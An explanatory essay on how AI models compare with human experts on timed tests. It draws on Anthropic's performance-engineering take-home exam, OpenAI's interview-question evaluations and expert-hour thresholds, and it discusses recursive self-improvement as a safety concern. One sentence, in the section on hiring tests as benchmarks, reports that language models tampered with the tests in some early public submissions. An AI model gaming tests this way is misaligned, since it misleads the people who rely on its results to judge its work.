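# When AI Outscores Human Experts on Timed Tests: What It Shows About Autonomous Research

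## What it means to say a model beat the experts

In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic announced, in *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, that its new model had scored higher than any job candidate ever had on a two-hour take-home engineering exam. Applicants take the exam alone on their own computers, and its designer, Tristan Hume, writes in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations* that over 1,000 of them have completed it. The result raises the question of how much closer a model is to doing research by itself when it beats the best human on a narrow, timed task.

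### Benchmarks, agents and baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. Many benchmarks for language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce more of it) consist of questions with known answers, and the score is the share that the model gets right. Once models score close to the maximum, the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them, and researchers call it saturated.

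A language-model agent runs commands on a computer, reads the output and chooses its next command. The software that gives the model its tools, runs its attempts and keeps it working is called the harness. A score reflects both the model and its harness, and the harness matters more than newcomers tend to expect. On one web-research benchmark, Anthropic measured Opus 4.5 at 70.48 percent without a set of tools for managing memory and directing helper agents, and at 85.30 percent with them.

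The human baseline is the score, or spread of scores, that people achieved on the same task as the model. A reader can do little with it alone. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's.

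In a typical timed expert task, unlike a question-and-answer test, the goal is to speed up a program that already runs correctly but slowly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an article on how far AI already speeds up the company's own work, describes one such test that the company runs on every model it releases. The model receives code that trains a small AI system and has to make that code run as fast as possible while it still passes the same correctness checks. The score measures the speedup, which has no upper limit except what the hardware allows. The model can also measure the speed itself any number of times and keep trying to improve it. An extra hour therefore allows more measured attempts, whereas it would help little on a multiple-choice exam that someone has already finished. For this reason, interpreting a score requires knowing the time budget (the time that a person or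 model may spend).

### The steps of a research project

"Research" includes several kinds of work, and a single test rarely covers all of them. Anthropic divides the work of building a leading AI model into engineering, which is writing code and running the systems, and research, which is deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to try next. A project has six steps, from choosing a question to checking the result. Autonomous research capability is the ability to carry out all six without human direction.

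| Step | What it involves | Does a timed optimisation task exercise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a question | Judging what is worth finding out | No. The test's designer chose it |
| Design | Deciding what to change, what to measure and what to compare against | In part. The measure is fixed, but the model picks which changes to try |
| Build | Writing the code for the experiment | Yes |
| Run | Carrying it out and fixing what breaks | Yes |
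| Interpret | Working out what a result means and whether to trust it | Narrowly. The timer gives a clear number, though the model may have to work out the cause |
| Decide what next | Going on, changing direction or giving up | Narrowly. The model picks the next speed-up, never a different goal |

Anthropic calls its speed-up exercise a "miniature version of an experimental research loop", and the table suggests that this is fair for the middle of the loop but not for its two ends. Using data through May 2026, the company reported that Claude could match or outperform skilled humans at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in choosing goals.

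The optimisation task does need judgement. A person with two hours and a slow program has to guess which of a dozen possible changes will speed it up, and drop the ones that don't. But they can test every guess within the session by timing the program. A researcher who picks a poor question may not find out for months, and no correctness check will flag the mistake.

### Four meanings of "human-level"

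The phrase "human-level" can stand for at least four claims, and announcements slide between them easily.

The weakest claim that a model beat the experts is that it scored above the average person tested. A stronger claim, which Anthropic made in its announcement, is that it scored above the best person tested. An even stronger claim is that it would score above the best person alive. A different kind of claim is that the model could replace the person at work.

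*Watson &amp; Holmes* (2026), a benchmark for comparing human and machine reasoning, shows how far apart the first three claims can be on a single test. The average human score was 1.43 and the best was 1.80. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 1.45, just enough for the weakest claim. Another OpenAI model, o3-pro, scored 2.14, beating everyone who took part. Yet when the researchers assumed that human scores follow a bell curve, they placed o3-pro at the 99th percentile, which means that about one person in a hundred would do as well or better. Under the same assumption, the percentiles in the results imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.32 points, which puts the best human tested near the 88th percentile, a score that about one person in eight would beat.

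The gap between the best person tested and the best person alive depends on how many people took the test and who they were. If *n* people take a test and one more person from the same pool then takes it, the newcomer has a 1 in *n* + 1 chance of setting a new record, ignoring ties. That chance is one in eight after seven people and about one in a thousand after a thousand. A large pool makes "best human" a much higher standard, but only for the kind of person in the pool, and the world's leading specialists may never have applied for the job.

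Adding more test-takers cannot establish the fourth claim. Anthropic acknowledged this limit in its announcement, which listed collaboration, communication and "the instincts that develop over years" among the things the exam leaves out. Employers can accept those gaps when they test people because they also interview candidates and read their work histories, and because someone who does well on a hard exam has usually picked up related skills too. Whether the same is true of a model has to be tested. This is a question of construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability that people take it to measure.

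### Two earlier claims

This section looks at two earlier claims that a machine had matched human professionals, one in translation and one in law. Models have since gone well past the level that was in dispute, but the cases are still useful because they show what went wrong in the comparisons.

Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018), in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, reported that a Microsoft system translated news as well as professional translators did. They defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the quality scores that human judges gave to the two sets of translations. The judges were bilingual crowd workers who rated one sentence at a time from 0 to 100. Microsoft's best system averaged 69.0 and the professional translation 68.5, which was not a significant difference. Another human translation of the same sentences,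 supplied by the organisers of a yearly translation competition, averaged 62.1, significantly below the machine. The Microsoft team also said that parity did not mean the translations were free of errors, and that it might not carry over to other languages or kinds of text.

A finding of "no significant difference" means little if the judges had little chance of seeing a difference. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, gave the same translations to professional translators. When these raters compared the accuracy of single sentences, they preferred the machine in 50 percent of cases and the human in 41 percent, which was not a significant difference. When they compared whole articles, they preferred the machine in 37 percent of cases and the human in 52 percent, which was significant. In one six-sentence article about a phone app, the human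 translator used the same name for the app throughout, while the machine used three different names, an inconsistency that a rater who saw only one of the sentences could not catch.

The test sentences were also flawed. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) points out that half of the Chinese sentences were themselves translations from English, and translated text tends to be simpler. Raters ranked the human translation significantly higher than the machine's on sentences first written in Chinese, but this advantage disappeared on the other half. One of the researchers then marked errors in 150 sentences without knowing which translation was which, and found at least one error in 118 of the machine's sentences and 81 of the professional translator's. This result comes from one annotator and one language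 pair, but it fits the rest of the evidence.

The organisers of the translation competition later adopted much of this advice, and machines then passed the stricter test as well. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 2025 round, which used texts in their original language, whole documents and professional annotators, the human translation reached the top group in only 6 of 15 language pairs. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) re-examined the rounds in which experts had marked individual errors. The human translation came first in 5 of 6 language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of 3 in 2024. The earlier exception was Chinese to English, the pair in Microsoft's claim, where the human translation finished twelfth of sixteen in 2023. Carelessness may partly explain that low ranking, since annotators found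 errors in 87 percent of the human translation's segments.

The second case concerns the Uniform Bar Exam, a licensing exam for lawyers that many US states share. In its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated version, which it placed in the top 10 percent of test takers. The exam's administrators publish no percentiles, so they have to be estimated. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found that the 90th-percentile figure matched a chart from a February sitting in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July, and they score much lower than candidates in general. The same score was at about the 68th percentile among July candidates, the 62nd among people taking the exam for the first time, and the 48th among those who passed, with the essays alone at the 15th. The last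 two comparisons assume that scores follow a bell curve, and VnExpress reported in *Stellar or so-so?* that the researchers who ran the original simulation rejected the re-estimate.

Changing the comparison group thus moved GPT-4 from the top tenth to about the middle, with the same score. A separate problem was how much the score showed about legal work. Barros, Moore and Barros-King argued in *Rethinking Generative AI's Performance on the Bar Exam* that bar exam questions contain many cues to the legal issue at stake. They gave GPT-4 a law school question with far fewer cues, which described a disputed driveway and asked for a discussion of the issues. GPT-4 listed general points about driveway rights and missed the rule that decided the case. When the researchers named the rule, the answer improved a good deal but still reached the wrong conclusion. Spotting the issue unprompted is a core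 part of a lawyer's job, much as finding the question is part of a scientist's.

This limit did not last either. The same researchers found GPT-5 markedly better at such questions in August 2025. GPT-5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking both reached the maximum score of 180 on the LSAT, the US law school admission test, according to *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026). The critics in both fields were right about the comparisons they examined, but anyone who took their findings as a lasting limit on machines would have been wrong within a few years. A flawed comparison is a reason to doubt that a model has reached expert level, but it gives little guidance on how long reaching it will take.

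### Why safety policies track research ability

AI research has a special place in safety planning because its product is better AI. A system that could do the whole job could design and build its own successor, which could do the same in turn. Anthropic calls this recursive self-improvement and said in 2026 that it had not yet happened and was not inevitable. One worry is that people would have less time to test each new system before the next one arrived. Another is that small faults in a model's aims could grow as models build their successors, while people understand each generation less well. Leading developers therefore include AI research among the capability thresholds in their safety policies, the levels of ability at which they commit to stronger safeguards.

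How much a model speeds up a research project depends on which of the six steps it can take over. Computer engineers calculate the overall speedup with Amdahl's law. If a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Suppose building and running experiments takes up 60 percent of a project and AI makes those two steps a hundred times faster. The project then goes about 2.5 times faster, because the other 40 percent still takes people as long as before. If AI made all six steps a hundred times faster, the whole project would be a hundred times faster too.

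## Hiring tests given to models

Hume created an exam to hire performance engineers, and Claude Opus 4.5 later beat it. These engineers make programs run faster on accelerators, the specialised chips on which companies train and run AI models. Faster programs let researchers run more experiments on the same chips, so performance engineers speed up the building and running steps of research, but someone else chooses the experiments.

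In November 2023 Anthropic was preparing to train Claude 3 Opus. It had secured large new clusters of accelerators but had too few engineers to use them well. Hume asked people on Twitter to get in touch, and more promising candidates replied than the company could interview, so he spent two weeks designing a take-home test to sort them. In January 2026 he published an account of the test, including how successive Claude models defeated it.

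### The chip and the task

Hume wrote a program that simulates a fictional accelerator chip similar to Google's TPUs, and applicants wrote code to run on it. The simulator counted the clock cycles, or ticks of the chip's clock, that the code took to finish, and fewer cycles meant a better score. Because it counted cycles instead of seconds, the speed of the computer running the simulator did not affect the score.

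Code runs slowly on this simulated chip unless the programmer takes advantage of its hardware. The chip has a scratchpad, a fast memory that the programmer has to fill and empty with explicit instructions, whereas an ordinary processor manages its fast memory automatically. It also has vector operations, each of which applies the same step to many numbers at once. Several execution units can work during the same cycle if the programmer packs their instructions together, which is possible only when none of the instructions depends on another's result. The first version of the chip also had several cores that could split the work.

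These gains multiply. Suppose a program has to add 800 pairs of numbers, which takes 800 cycles at one addition per cycle. If a vector operation handles eight pairs at once, it takes 100 cycles, and if two vector units work in the same cycle, it takes 50. Further gains are harder to find because the arithmetic units sit idle whenever their data arrives late.

The program that applicants had to speed up sends many items down a tree of data and works out at each branching point where an item goes next. It also hashes numbers (scrambles them by a fixed recipe), according to *Welcome to the Performance Challenge*, Mintlify's guide to the version that Anthropic later made public. Vector operations do the same thing to every number, so items that turn in different directions are awkward for them. One known solution is to calculate each item's next position by arithmetic, so that every item goes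 through the same instructions whichever way it turns. Hume based the task on a classic machine learning problem that only a few applicants had met before. He avoided neural networks because most performance engineers had not yet worked on them and could learn the details on the job.

Applicants started with a program that gave correct results but did one thing at a time. According to *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge*, by the investment firm Paradigm, they had to rewrite one function so that it did the same computation in as few cycles as they could. The public version begins close to where the original did, and Mintlify puts its starting program at 147,734 cycles. A viewer showed applicants every instruction the chip carried out. The original test also contained a bug that they had to find first, because Hume wanted to see whether they could build their own debugging tools.

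Hume wanted the problem to resemble the job and be enjoyable enough that good engineers would want to do it. It could not depend on a single insight, since a strong applicant might miss one by bad luck. Scores had to spread widely, with so much left to improve that even the best applicants would still have ideas to try when time ran out. He chose a take-home format because engineers rarely have to finish code within an hour, and because applicants could work without being watched. He set a limit of four hours. Anthropic normally asks applicants to do take-home tests without AI, but Hume allowed it, partly because he expected longer problems to be harder for AI to solve completely.

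### Evidence that the test found good engineers

Hume considers the test a good predictor of performance at work. One applicant from the Twitter batch scored far above everyone else. Soon after joining Anthropic, he was speeding up kernels, the small programs that do the heaviest computation on an accelerator, and he worked around a compiler bug that was blocking a launch. Over the next year and a half, the test helped Anthropic hire most of its performance engineering team. Several of the team's best engineers came straight from an undergraduate degree, and Anthropic was confident enough to hire them because of their test results.

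Hume describes individual successes but gives no correlation between test scores and later performance, and Anthropic cannot know how the applicants it rejected would have done. Still, a test that repeatedly picks out inexperienced people who then excel probably measures something that matters for the job, at least when people take it.

### How Claude caught up

Models had already beaten another of Hume's interview questions before they beat the take-home. In 2023 he wrote a question for live interviews that relied more on problem solving than on knowledge, because early Claude models already knew a lot about the common tasks in Anthropic's other questions. Claude 3 Opus solved the first part and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the second. Anthropic kept using the question because its other live questions were no harder for models.

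By May 2025, more than half of the applicants who took the take-home test would have scored better by giving the whole problem to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Hume then tried an early version of Claude Opus 4, which beat almost every solution that humans had produced within the four-hour limit. The test could still identify the very strongest applicants, but it was no longer much use for assessing the rest.

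Hume started version 2 at the point where Opus 4 had begun to struggle. Applicants now received a program that already ran in 18,532 cycles, about eight times faster than the original slow one. He tidied the starter code, added new features to the chip and removed the multiple cores, which Claude had already learned to exploit. He also cut the time limit to two hours, but only because applicants had trouble finding four free hours, which was delaying hiring by weeks. Version 2 depended more on clever ideas and less on debugging or writing a lot of code.

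Version 2 lasted several months. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Hume watched the model work on it in Claude Code for two hours. The model passed the threshold that Anthropic set for applicants in less than an hour. Then it stopped, having concluded that the chip could not move data to and from memory any faster. Most people reach the same conclusion, which is correct if the number of loads is fixed. To take another invented example, a chip that can load two numbers per cycle needs at least 1,500 cycles to load 3,000 numbers, however well the programmer packs the other instructions. But a programmer can get past such a limit by restructuring the computation so that it needs fewer loads, and version 2 contained tricks for getting around its memory limit.

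Hume told the model what cycle count was possible. After a while it found the trick, and it kept improving its program. By the end of the two hours it had reached 1,790 cycles, about the same as the best applicant's result in the same time.

The hint makes this result harder to interpret. Someone who knows that a much better score exists also knows that the apparent limit is false and that further searching is worthwhile. Hume did not reveal the trick, so the model still did the difficult part, but he mentions no such hint for applicants. The applicant who set the human record also had help, from Claude 4, which they used heavily and steered along the way. The session therefore compared a new model that had one hint from the test's designer with a skilled person directing an older model.

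Despite these complications, Claude improved quickly. In about half a year, it went from beating most applicants to matching the best one, even though Hume had made the test harder in between.

Opus 4.5 matched the best applicant by reaching 1,790 cycles, but the company's performance engineers still had plenty to do. Hume lists difficult debugging, designing systems, working out how to verify that systems are correct, and making Claude's code simpler. He writes that these skills are hard to test objectively without a lot of time or shared context. The test had a record of finding good engineers among human applicants, but at least in January 2026, a top score did not mean that the model could do the whole job.

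### The launch claim and its footnote

Anthropic announced that Opus 4.5 had scored higher than any applicant within two hours. According to a footnote, the record came from "parallel test-time compute", a method that runs several attempts and selects from among them. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while it works on a task. Hume watched an ordinary session without this method, but his post supports the claim. He reports that runs in the company's internal harness for parallel test-time compute lowered the score to 1,579 cycles in two hours, 12 percent fewer than in the ordinary session. He does not say whether those runs also received a hint.

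The announcement's main text mentioned neither the parallel attempts nor the fact that a single ordinary session had only tied. Both results are impressive, but the ordinary session is closer to what an engineer would see after giving the model a problem and waiting. The record score shows what Anthropic could get out of the model with extra computation and purpose-built software.

The accounts also differ on what happens without a time limit.

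| Account | How the model worked | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, launch claim and footnote | Parallel attempts | 2 hours | Better than any applicant |
| Hume | One Claude Code session, with a hint | 2 hours | About level with the best applicant in 2 hours |
| Anthropic, launch footnote | Claude Code | No limit | Level with the best applicant ever |
| Hume | Harness, for many hours | No limit | Substantially worse than the best human solution |

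In the notes accompanying the public code, Anthropic (2026) agreed with Hume that the best human solution was substantially better than any of Claude's listed scores, but declined to say by how much. The footnote and the post could both be right if the footnote's "best-ever human candidate" was the best applicant within the two-hour limit, whom the Claude Code session matched in Hume's account, but neither document confirms this. According to Hume, the model had not equalled the best human work on the problem, though someone who read only the announcement and its footnote could easily conclude that it had.

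### Two attempts at a replacement

Anthropic was about to release a model that could match its best applicants on the test. Some of Hume's colleagues suggested banning AI from the test. He resisted, partly because a ban would be hard to enforce and partly because people still played a vital role in the company's work alongside AI, and he thought a test should be able to show that. Others suggested accepting only applicants who did much better than Claude Code alone. Hume worried that because people spend about half of the two hours reading and understanding the problem, while Claude starts work at once, an applicant who tried to direct Claude might always be behind, and the best strategy could be to just watch it work.

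Hume decided to look for a harder problem instead, and began with one of the trickier optimisations from his own work at Anthropic. It involved transposing data (turning rows into columns) without causing bank conflicts. A chip's memory is divided into banks, and a conflict occurs when two requests need the same bank at once and one has to wait. He reduced this to a simpler problem on a simulated chip, and Claude wrote the code for the new test in less than a day.

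Opus 4.5 then found a solution that Hume had not thought of. It rearranged the entire computation to avoid transposing the data. This would not have worked in the real case that Hume took the problem from, but he had accidentally made it possible by simplifying the problem to fit a short test.

Hume changed the problem to block that approach. The model made some progress but did not find the most efficient solution, so the new test seemed to work. To check, he gave the model more time to think, and it solved the problem, including the bank conflicts. Its earlier failure was due to too little thinking time rather than a limit on its ability.

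Hume later thought he had chosen a poor problem. Engineers have struggled with transposition and bank conflicts on many kinds of chip, so Claude's training data probably contained a lot about them. Claude could draw on that earlier work, whereas Hume had worked out his solution from first principles.

For his second attempt, Hume looked for something that few people had written about. He drew on the programming games of the studio Zachtronics, in which players write programs with very few, oddly restricted instructions. In one game, each chip holds only about ten instructions and can store only one or two values, so players use tricks such as treating the position in the program as memory. Hume wrote a set of puzzles in this style, scored by how few instructions a solution needs. He left out tools for seeing what a program is doing so that applicants would have to decide whether they were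 worth building.

Opus 4.5 failed the first puzzle Hume tried. He wrote more, and colleagues confirmed that people who knew the puzzles less well than him could still outperform the model. Early results from applicants were also promising. Their scores matched the quality of their past work well, and one of Hume's most capable colleagues scored higher than any applicant had so far.

Hume concludes that the old test worked because it resembled real work, and that the new one works because it simulates novel work. It is plausible that models do better on familiar kinds of problem, and both redesigns fit that idea, but two problems are a small sample, and they differ in more than familiarity. The puzzles come in many independent parts, use a different measure of success and provide no debugging tools. Hume was also looking for a problem that Claude could not solve, and would have discarded the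 puzzles if it had solved them. He does not report giving the model extra thinking time on the puzzles, although extra time overturned his first impression of the transposition problem. The result also concerns a single model from November 2025, and Hume himself wondered how long the new test would last.

If familiarity does explain the difference, a model could do much of the daily work of a research project very well, because that work consists of applying known techniques to new cases, as in the transposition problem. It could still struggle where nobody has written anything useful yet.

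### OpenAI's interview questions

OpenAI has also tested models with its own hiring questions, though it compared the models only with each other. It reported the results in system cards, documents that describe a new model's abilities, risks and safety tests. The card for o1-preview and o1-mini, two models that reason at length before they answer, describes 97 multiple-choice questions on machine learning and 18 self-contained coding problems (OpenAI, 2024). All of them came from, or matched, the questions in OpenAI's interviews for research engineers. They were part of its assessment of "model autonomy", which includes a model's ability to improve itself.

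For each multiple-choice question, OpenAI took the consensus of 32 answers from the model. For the coding problems, it reported how many the model solved on a single attempt and how many it solved at least once in 128 attempts. OpenAI allowed so many because the interview problems include unit tests, short programs that check whether code works, so anyone with 128 solutions could test them all and submit one that passes. But no human applicant could write 128 solutions during an interview, and the extra attempts greatly raise the chance of success. A model that solves a problem on only 2 percent of its attempts has a chance of 1 − 0.98<sup>128</sup>, or about 92 percent, of solving it at least once.

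On the multiple-choice questions, the older model GPT-4o scored 59.8 percent (58 out of 97), and the version of o1-preview without safety measures scored 80.4 percent (78 out of 97). Scores then stopped rising. In February 2025, OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reported 80 percent for GPT-4.5, o1 and o3-mini. OpenAI did not explain why. Perhaps some of the remaining questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers in the answer key.

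Coding scores went higher. OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card*, from January 2025, reported 92 percent on single attempts, though GPT-4.5 scored only 79 percent a month later. The test has 18 problems, each worth 5.6 points, so small differences between models mean little. In OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024), for example, the finished o1 was 10 percent ahead of GPT-4o on coding, while the version of o1-preview without safety measures had been 15 points ahead three months earlier. In April 2025, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reported near-perfect coding scores for both models and concluded that the test seemed saturated.

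None of these cards gives a human applicant's score or the score needed to get the job. OpenAI described the test as measuring whether a model could pass its interviews, but readers cannot tell which model, if any, did. The cards do show how quickly models improved on questions that OpenAI considers relevant to the job.

In its system cards from September 2024 to April 2025, OpenAI repeatedly warned that doing well on interview questions does not show that a model can handle longer work. The questions take about an hour, while real machine learning research takes from a month to over a year.

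Other results from the same period support the caveat. OpenAI also asked models to reproduce code changes that its employees had made. The o3 model, which was near-perfect on the interview problems, succeeded on 44 percent of these. It scored 18 percent on PaperBench, which tests whether models can replicate published AI research from scratch. The code changes and the interview problems differ in more than length, because models could see the tests for the interview problems but not those for the code changes. But a research engineer also has to write code without knowing exactly how someone will check it.

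The interview scores seem to have had little influence on OpenAI's risk ratings. The company rated o3-mini "Medium" for autonomy because of its results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that models have to fix. It withheld a "High" rating because the model did poorly on tests of real research work. Passing an interview test does not show that a model can do research. The test is most useful when a model fails it, because a model that cannot answer basic questions about machine learning is unlikely to be able to do the research.

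OpenAI dropped the two parts of the test separately. In July 2025, *ChatGPT Agent*, the system card for an agent that can browse the web, left out the coding problems because models had saturated them. It kept the multiple-choice questions, on which every model since o1 had scored about the same. The next month, *GPT-5*, the system card for that model, left both parts out of its self-improvement tests. It gave no reason for removing the multiple-choice questions, but a test on which every new model gets 80 percent doesn't help tell them apart.

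The remaining tests used tasks closer to the company's real work. One asked models to diagnose 20 problems that had each taken an OpenAI team more than a day to solve, and GPT-5's reasoning model scored highest, at 2 percent. OpenAI's later system card for GPT-5.2 still included PaperBench and the test based on employees' code changes.

### What a hiring test offers as a benchmark

Companies that use a hiring test as a benchmark get human scores at almost no extra cost. Applicants have good reason to try hard because they want the job, and a researcher who had to pay skilled engineers for two or four hours each would struggle to recruit as many. OpenAI must have had similar data from its interviews but published none, and so gave up the main advantage of this kind of test.

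Anthropic also benefited from a graded scale. Hume had wanted a wide spread of scores to tell good applicants from excellent ones, and the same spread later let Anthropic measure each model's progress. The scale remained useful after models outscored the applicants, because a program that runs in 1,790 cycles can still be made faster. OpenAI's coding problems had a maximum score, which models nearly reached within seven months of the first of these cards.

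Keeping a test private makes it less likely that a model saw the answers during training, though any applicant could have shared their copy. Secrecy also doesn't prevent a model from having studied many similar problems, and Hume's transposition problem, for example, was new but could be solved with existing techniques.

Secrecy also makes the result hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic chose the test, ran the model, held the human scores and announced the outcome. The result was good publicity for a product it was launching. It has not published the distribution of applicants' scores. When it released the original test in January 2026, outsiders could examine the task and try other models on it, although language models had tampered with the tests in some of the first submissions. The release also ended the problem's usefulness as a private benchmark, because later models may train on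 solutions posted online.

Recruiters have to change a hiring test when a model catches up with the applicants, but researchers need the test to stay the same so they can measure progress. Version 2 had a different starting program, a different chip and half the time, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those from version 1. Hume had also built it around Opus 4's weaknesses, which made it a better test of people who had access to that model but less representative of the job.

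The puzzles moved even further from realistic work. Hume regretted this and wrote that "realism may be a luxury we no longer have". A high score on the puzzles is therefore weaker evidence of ability to do the job than a high score on the original test was.

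## Scores expressed in hours of human work

Research tasks that take a day or a week seldom come with human scores, as a hiring test does, so developers often instead state how many hours a skilled person would need to reach a certain score. That score is an expert-hours threshold, and a model passes it by scoring higher.

### How a score becomes a number of hours

To set a threshold, a developer has an expert solve the task, records the solution's score and assigns it a number of hours. The hours can be timed, but they are often estimated.

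According to its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic estimated how many hours of human effort various scores on its internal AI research suite represent. Experts wrote reference solutions for most of the tasks. The card does not give the number of experts or report any timed attempts, so it is hard to judge how much the estimates would change if a different expert had done the work.

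| Task | What the model has to do | Level and estimated human hours | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernels | Speed up a kernel | 4× = 1 hour; 200× = 8 hours | 252× (best run) |
| Small-model training | Speed up code that trains a small language model | 4× = 4–8 hours | 16.5× (average) |
| Forecasting, easy version | Predict how a quantity changes over time | Error of 5.8 = 4 hours (lower is better) | 5.66 (best run) |
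| Forecasting, hard version | The same, against a stricter level | Error of 5.3 = 40 hours | 5.71 (best run), not passed |
| Text-based reinforcement learning | Write software that helps an older, weaker model do better at a text-based task | 0.9 = 8 hours | 0.975 (best run); mean below 0.9 |
| Quadruped | Train a four-legged robot to move well | 12 = 4 hours | 19.5 and 19.2 in two versions (best runs); medians also passed |
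| Compiler | Write a program that translates an unfamiliar programming language into runnable code | 90% of complex tests = 40 hours | 69.4%, not passed |

Many of these scores are the best of several runs. On the text-based task, the best run passed the eight-hour level but the mean did not. On the kernel task, the mean was above Anthropic's pass mark of 100×, but the card does not compare it with the eight-hour level of 200×.

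Anthropic had a good reason to report the best run. It built the suite to rule out dangerous abilities, with tests where failing shows that a model lacks an ability but passing does not show that it has it. Such tests should give the model every chance to succeed, and Anthropic even counted the highest score from any version of the model saved during training. Using the best score also favors the model in a comparison with a person.

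The kernel task also shows how unevenly scores convert into hours. Going from 4× to 200×, a 50-fold increase in speed, takes about seven more hours by Anthropic's estimate. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview added a third estimate, 40 hours for 300×, so the 1.5-fold increase from 200× to 300× takes another 32 hours. The 252× that Opus 4.5 reached falls somewhere between eight and 40 hours, but three estimates are too few to place it more precisely.

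Changing the harness can move a model's score across the whole range. On the same task, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 190× with the standard harness, just under the eight-hour level and below its predecessor's score. With an experimental harness, it reached 427×, well past the 40-hour level.

Later models passed most of the remaining levels. Mythos Preview brought the error in the hard forecasting task down to 4.55, well past the 40-hour level. No model had passed the compiler task by July 2026, when Claude Opus 5 scored 80.9 percent, below the 85.3 percent Claude Mythos 5 had scored a month earlier. Opus 5 also missed the forecasting level that Mythos 5 had passed, so a newer model does not always score higher in hours. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the company did not run the suite for that model, because recent models had beaten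 the highest human baselines on many of the tasks.

### The training-speed test

*When AI builds itself* uses the small-model training task, a speed-up exercise, to show how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The starting code runs on an ordinary processor, and an expert's reference solution achieved a 4× speedup. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3× in May 2025 and that Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. It said this part of research had gone from "super helpful to superhuman in under a year".

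In June 2026 the company found a fault in the test. The measured time depends on the processor, and earlier runs had used whichever of several processor types was free. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (the same model with different safeguards) gives new results for recent models, averaged over about 30 attempts each on one fixed processor.

| Model | First published speedup | Speedup on the fixed processor |
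|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 3.0× | 4.0× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.5× | 6.6× |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5× | 16.5× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 30.1× | 30.8× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 51.9× | 60.8× |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 34.8× | 50.7× |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | None | 32.6× |
| Claude Mythos 5 | None | 69.6× |

The corrections are large for some models and negligible for others, but the overall rise remains. The June card lists the published value for Mythos Preview as 42.4×, but that model's own card gives 51.9×, and the discrepancy is still unexplained. The re-run value is higher than both, so wherever the error is, it did not inflate the trend.

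In the re-run, Opus 4, a model from May 2025, scored 3.95×, almost exactly the expert's level. The expert's result is the only human one on the scale, so every later score is an extrapolation beyond it. Opus 4.8 scored low, although its best attempts came close to the best of Opus 4.7. Its transcripts show that it usually made one further round of improvements and then judged the result good enough, so the average score reflects persistence as well as skill.

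By July, scores on the test had stopped rising. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a score of 68.5×, about the same as Mythos 5's, and introduces a harder version of the test that starts from already optimised code. After Anthropic stopped running the suite, the closest substitute was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a restricted form of a public contest in training a small model quickly. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, runs the speedrun and found Mythos 5.1 markedly better at it than Fable 5 and Opus 5, but thought Anthropic might have trained the model on similar tasks. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because of its performance on the same speedrun.

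### Why 52× is not thirteen times a human

If both programs ran on the same hardware, Mythos Preview's would train the small language model about 13 times as fast as the expert's (52 divided by 4). This ratio doesn't measure how much better Mythos Preview is than a skilled researcher, because the expert's result reflects only four to eight hours of work.

Comparing ability would require knowing how long an expert would take to reach 52×, but Anthropic has published no human result beyond 4×. In the kernel estimates, a 50-fold improvement early in the task takes eight times as many hours, while a later 1.5-fold improvement takes five times as many. An expert might reach 52× in a few days if the training test resembles the early part of the kernel task, but might need months or never get there if it resembles the later part.

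Speedups also multiply, which makes large ones look more impressive than they are. If each good idea doubled the speed, the expert's 4× speedup would require two ideas and the model's 52× about 5.7. The model's speedup is 13 times the expert's, but it would require nearly three times as many ideas. Real improvements differ in size and difficulty, so counting ideas is no better as a measure of ability, but it shows how much the model's lead depends on the choice of scale.

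The speedup also depends on the starting code. If a model cuts a program's running time from 52 minutes to one minute, the speedup is 52×. If a programmer had already cut the time to 13 minutes by fixing the most obvious waste, the same finished program would count as only a 13× speedup. Anthropic's harder version of the test shows this effect with real models.

| Model | Original starting code | Already optimised starting code |
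|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 69.6× | 8.4× |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.5× | 14.2× |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5 score about the same on the original test, but Opus 5 does much better on the harder one. If the harder test starts from the expert's 4× solution, which the card implies but does not state, Opus 5's finished programs would be about 57 times as fast as the original code and Mythos 5's about 33 times. Part of the difference from the original results may come from the prompt, which Anthropic also made more neutral for the harder test. Anthropic equates a 4× speedup with four to eight hours of human work on both tests, which is odd because a fourfold gain should be much harder on code that an expert has already improved.

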